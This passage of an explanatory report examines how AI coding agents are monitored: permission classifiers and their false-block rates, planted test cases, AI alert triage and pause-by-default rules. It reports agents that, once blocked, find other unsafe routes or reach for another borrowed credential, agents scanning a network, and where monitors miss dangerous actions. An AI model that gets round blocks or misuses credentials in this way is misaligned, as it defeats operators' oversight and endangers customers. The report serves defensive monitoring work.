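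Blocking an action doesn't make the rest of the task safe either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of rules and checks for agents. In one, a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that the 5% figure comes from a single study, and they give most of the field's main claims the lowest rating for certainty. An agent that cannot use one borrowed token may look for another. Anthropic's system limits this by stopping the agent after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and OpenAI's also stops after repeated denials.

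### How often checks stop harmless work

Published figures on false stops vary widely. *AgentGuard* (2026) gave Claude Code extra rules that its system had learned from earlier runs that went wrong. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test of general monitoring rules on recorded runs. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) used a small language model to separate legitimate instructions from an attacker's.

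| Source | Harm caught | Effect on harmless work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 83% of 52 real dangerous actions | 0.4% of actions blocked |
| Trębacz and colleagues | 90.3% of invented cases of overreach | 0.9% of requests that users had approved denied |
| *Tether* | All of 344 harmful runs | 4.7% of runs blocked |
| *AgentGuard* | Correct handling of harmful steps rose from 25.0% to 62.7% | Completed tasks fell from 49% to 42% |
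| *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* | 70% to 72% of attacks flagged | 29.3% of runs flagged |
| *What Can Be Enforced?* | 99% of an attacker's instructions | 78% of legitimate instructions blocked |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because some count actions and others count whole runs. If a session contains 50 checked actions and the classifier wrongly blocks each with a probability of 0.4%, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996^50, or 18%, which is higher than the 4.7% for *Tether*. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports a figure in the same range from the software company Gusto, where about 10% of Claude Code sessions included a denial, though some of those denials were presumably correct.

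How much a false block disrupts work also depends on what happens next. Anthropic's system tells the agent why it blocked the action and lets it try something else, so a false block usually leads to one retry. Stopping to ask the user is more disruptive. Suppose the invented service's sessions contain 50 actions each and its agents stop as often as OpenAI's did, three times in 10,000 actions. Users would face 15,000 interruptions a day. If the product team counted those as failures, the total would be 15 times the daily error budget. For an agent that makes payments in 2,000 sessions a day, the same rate would mean 30 interruptions. This is a good reason to keep the list of actions short and apply it where the losses could be large.

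Automatic checks save a great deal of time compared with asking a person to approve every risky action. Trębacz and colleagues say Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with them, and Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions. Neither figure is a comparison with having no checks. OpenAI monitors the delay its reviews add, but Trębacz and colleagues do not say how long it is.

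False stops can also reduce safety, because users work around them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run practically anything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command beginning with "python". An operator that blocks too much harmless work may therefore end up with fewer sessions that are checked at all.

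### Planted test cases

When reviewers report few safety problems, an operator cannot tell whether the agents are behaving well or the reviewers have stopped noticing. Airports have the same difficulty, since almost no passenger carries a bomb. Many use threat image projection, software that inserts a stored picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this method makes threats appear more often, gives screeners frequent feedback and lets the airport measure how well they detect threats.

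An operator could write a fake session record in which an agent takes somebody else's credential, and send it through the same logging, detector and queue as real records. If no alert appears, the detector or the logging has failed. If an alert appears and a reviewer dismisses it, the reviewer has missed a case they should have caught. The software should reveal that the record was a test as soon as the reviewer decides, before anyone wakes a colleague or stops a customer's agent.

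If the invented operator plants five test cases a day in the strict queue, after a month it will know the reviewers' detection rate to within about seven percentage points. It could hardly learn this from real cases, because nobody counts the ones that everyone missed. The tests take up 5 of the day's 100 readings, so staff will open about 4.5 real harmful sessions instead of 4.8. If they now recognise 70% of the harmful sessions they open, that rate must rise to 74% for them to catch as many as before.

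Planted cases are less certain to produce such a rise. They do counter the low-prevalence effect (people's tendency to miss what they rarely see) in the sense that they make the targets less rare. A stolen credential that appears once a month in the strict queue makes up 0.03% of alerts, and planting two such cases a day would raise that to 1.9%. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* argues from research on motivation that feedback could improve detection, but does not show that it does. A button that reopens the last alert would take less work to provide, and Fleck and Mitroff found that people catch some of their own slips when they can correct an answer. But the button would not help a reviewer who lacks the information to recognise a stolen credential.

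In the largest published test of this kind with a coding agent, professional testers refused a clearly dangerous command only 13.6% of the time (143 of 1,053). Anthropic had hired the 1,053 testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with such a command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have stopped 89.6%.

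Anthropic sells the product that performed best in the experiment. The testers had little at stake because they were not working on their own code. They were also approving requests in the middle of other work, while a safety reviewer has no other task at that moment. The experiment measured detection but did not try to improve it, so it does not show whether regular tests with feedback would have made the testers more careful.

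Planted attacks have improved at least one detector. In a two-week trial, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted invented attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that its classifier had missed. After Anthropic changed the classifier, Apollo tested it on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the share missed fell from 12% to 7%.

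OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work, along with decoys designed to reveal an intruder. A decoy could be a fake credential that no legitimate task needs, so any attempt to use it would be a fairly reliable alert. Such tests cover only harms that somebody thought of. Staff who see them often can also come to assume that an alarming session is probably another test, and so dismiss a real incident.

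### Triage by AI models

AI models can process far more alerts than people can. Ndichu and colleagues sort the research into four uses: removing false alerts before they reach the queue, ranking the rest, combining related alerts into one incident, and helping analysts investigate. One of the most promising filters, DeepCASE, groups alerts that follow similar sequences of events so that an analyst can judge each group as a whole. It reduced analysts' workload by about 90% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. Even that rate could be too high for agents, because 0.001% of the invented service's million sessions is ten, which is also the number of harmful sessions.

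Of the 87 main studies in the survey, only nine used evidence from real security operations. Six of these were peer-reviewed tests of a system, and Ndichu and colleagues co-wrote four of those six. Another 65 relied on public benchmarks, and only one of the 87 tested a system in more than one environment. Filters often fail when moved to a new environment. For example, a filter may have learned that a particular machine is always harmless because it was the previous company's security scanner.

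A common type of filter in the survey learns from analysts' past decisions. If tired analysts closed real alerts as harmless, the filter learns to close similar ones. The invented service produces 400 alerts a day about failed permission checks, and one every ten days is harmful. That is 146,000 alerts a year, about 37 of them harmful. If analysts dismissed 30% of the harmful ones by mistake, about 11 credential thefts are labeled "harmless" in the training data. Checking the filter against the same records won't reveal the problem, because repeating an analyst's mistake counts as a correct answer. Once the filter is running, nobody reads the alerts it closes, so nobody corrects the labels. Ndichu and colleagues call this risk suppression drift and say that research has barely explored how to deal with label errors.

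Spot checks correct the labels slowly. If staff read ten of the closed permission alerts each day, they will find an alert like the 11 mislabelled ones about once every three and a half years. Planted cases would expose the fault much sooner. An operator could also have a rested, senior reviewer judge a selection of old alerts again without seeing the first decision. The operator could also prevent the filter from closing anything on the list of consequential actions.

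Anthropic's classifier checks actions in two stages. The first is a quick check that leans towards blocking, and it stops 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower, more careful model then reviews only the flagged actions, which lowers false stops to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. This may be the right choice for a coding assistant that thousands of people use all day, but if an agent can empty a bank account, an operator might prefer to keep the first check's decision and accept the extra stops.

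AI triage doesn't always save time either. Ndichu and colleagues propose dividing the time an investigation takes without AI by the time it takes with AI, including the minutes analysts spend waiting for the model, checking its answer, switching between tools and finishing the work. If an investigation takes ten minutes by hand, and with AI it takes one minute to run, five to check, one to switch tools and four to finish, the result is 10 ÷ 11, or 0.91, so the AI has slowed the team down. According to the survey, 149 inexperienced analysts in a Microsoft trial of its own product were 26% faster and 7% more accurate with the AI. Nobody outside the company has repeated the trial.

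### Pausing by default

Before July 2026, OpenAI's responders could let an evaluation continue while they investigated an alert, but under the company's new rule they have to justify continuing. Monitors read the agents' reasoning and actions during training and evaluations, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and the staff paged may end the experiment themselves. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) gives the same two 30-minute limits, so an hour could pass between detection and a pause.

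That would still have been much faster than the response on 19 July. The effect on the decision of 27 June is harder to judge. Staff had confirmed that day that agents were scanning the network, so they could not have called the alert false. They could have called it accurate but harmless, and OpenAI doesn't say whether that is enough to avoid a pause. An operator that copies the rule should decide in advance whether it is, because accurate alerts about permitted activity are common in security work.

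The rest of the plan is less complete. OpenAI was still developing its list of severity triggers when it published the technical report in August. Its examples are attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and circumvention of another company's security controls. OpenAI plans to assign decisions such as isolating systems, telling affected outsiders, pausing and restarting, but does not say in the report who will make them. It is building software that ends the evaluation automatically if nobody answers a page. Its eventual goal, according to its blog post, is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

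Automatic shutdown needs a more precise detector than an alert does. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a monitor that uses an agent's pattern of steps to predict whether the agent will fail at a programming task. At a threshold with no false alarms, the monitor caught 11.3% of failures. At a lower threshold, it caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct, which is suitable for alerting a person, according to the paper. These were quality failures, and they were common. If harm is as rare as in the invented service, a detector that avoids false alarms might catch an even smaller share.

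OpenAI has not published how often its rule has led to a pause or how many pauses were unnecessary. As part of its wider response to the incident, the company paused training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. It described the costs and delays to its research as significant.

Pausing a service that customers are using is more disruptive than pausing a research run, so the operator has to decide in advance how much to pause. Stopping the invented operator's whole service for an hour would use up more than its monthly error budget, while stopping only the agent that makes payments in 2,000 sessions a day would interrupt 83 sessions. If an analyst had to wait two days for another team's answer, as in the case Chuvakin described, almost every severe alert would miss the deadline and end in a pause. To avoid this, the operator would have to give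 responders direct access to records of who owned which credential, which would be useful even without the rule. Staff may also be tempted to declare an alert false just before the deadline, so they should have to write down why.

### More pages, more reading and less trust

The section on alert thresholds gave an example of 20 alerts a day about an agent using another person's credential, 5% of them real. If each alert paged someone and took 30 minutes to assess, the work would take ten hours a day, much of it at night, and far exceed Google's limit on incidents. Instead, the operator could automatically cancel the session and revoke the credential, then investigate in the morning. It would page someone only if the cancellation or revocation failed, or if the agent had already used the credential to reach another system. This would cancel about 19 sessions a day in which the agent had done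 nothing wrong.

Safety reviews also involve reading more private material. At fifty safety alerts a day, reviewers read 1,500 customers' sessions a month, and at the strict setting the agent did nothing harmful in more than 1,400 of them. A random quality sample can leave out customers who object without losing much, but if a safety review leaves them out, nobody looks for harm in their sessions. Anthropic's study of how much harm occurred under different permission settings used only sessions from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. That respects the customers' choice, but the results may not apply to everyone else.

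Reviewers can lose trust in a safety alarm, just as users lose patience with permission requests. A high alert threshold helps, and so does telling reviewers what happened to the alerts they escalated. Planted cases give reviewers something to find, but reviewers may not have much trust in a queue where most of the serious cases are fake, either.

### Fewer alerts, and one team or two

Reliability engineers argue that the best way to protect a rare signal is to send people fewer and better alerts. OpenAI makes the same case in a post about its code-reviewing agent. The developers accepted that the agent would find somewhat fewer faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a defence that is slow or noisy. Anthropic has some evidence from real use, where it had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly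 asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those in which a classifier decided instead. Users chose their own settings and may have used them for different kinds of work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference, but the difference is at least in the direction that reliability engineers would expect.

Their argument is right about the number of alerts that people see, but it does not justify deleting the others. A rule can record every use of a new credential without paging anyone, and a model can search those records later. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* states the sensible principle that low-risk everyday actions should meet no friction and riskier ones should stop for review. Problems arise when a team measures only how many alerts it has removed, because alerts about the rarest harms add almost nothing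 to that number.

There is a similar argument over whether quality and safety monitoring should share a team. One combined team costs less, needs only one rota and sees both kinds of signal. OpenAI's experience supports combining them. An outage led its engineers to an intrusion that a security alert had not revealed, and several groups held pieces of information that nobody put together. The company is now centralising its incident response procedure. Supporters of separate teams reply that people responsible for meeting a service target will be slow to stop the service. Trębacz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI models. Because an agent built to finish tasks tends to treat a permission check as an obstacle, they have a separate model with no task to finish decide whether to grant permission.

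No study in this section directly compares combined and separate teams. The evidence on both sides is consistent with having the teams share logs, an incident procedure and an on-call rota for the most serious alerts, while the safety team keeps its own thresholds, reserved hours and the power to pause an agent. A company with five engineers cannot staff two teams, but it can make one person each week responsible for safety alerts, excuse that person from the service target, and let them stop an agent without asking whoever is responsible for the product.
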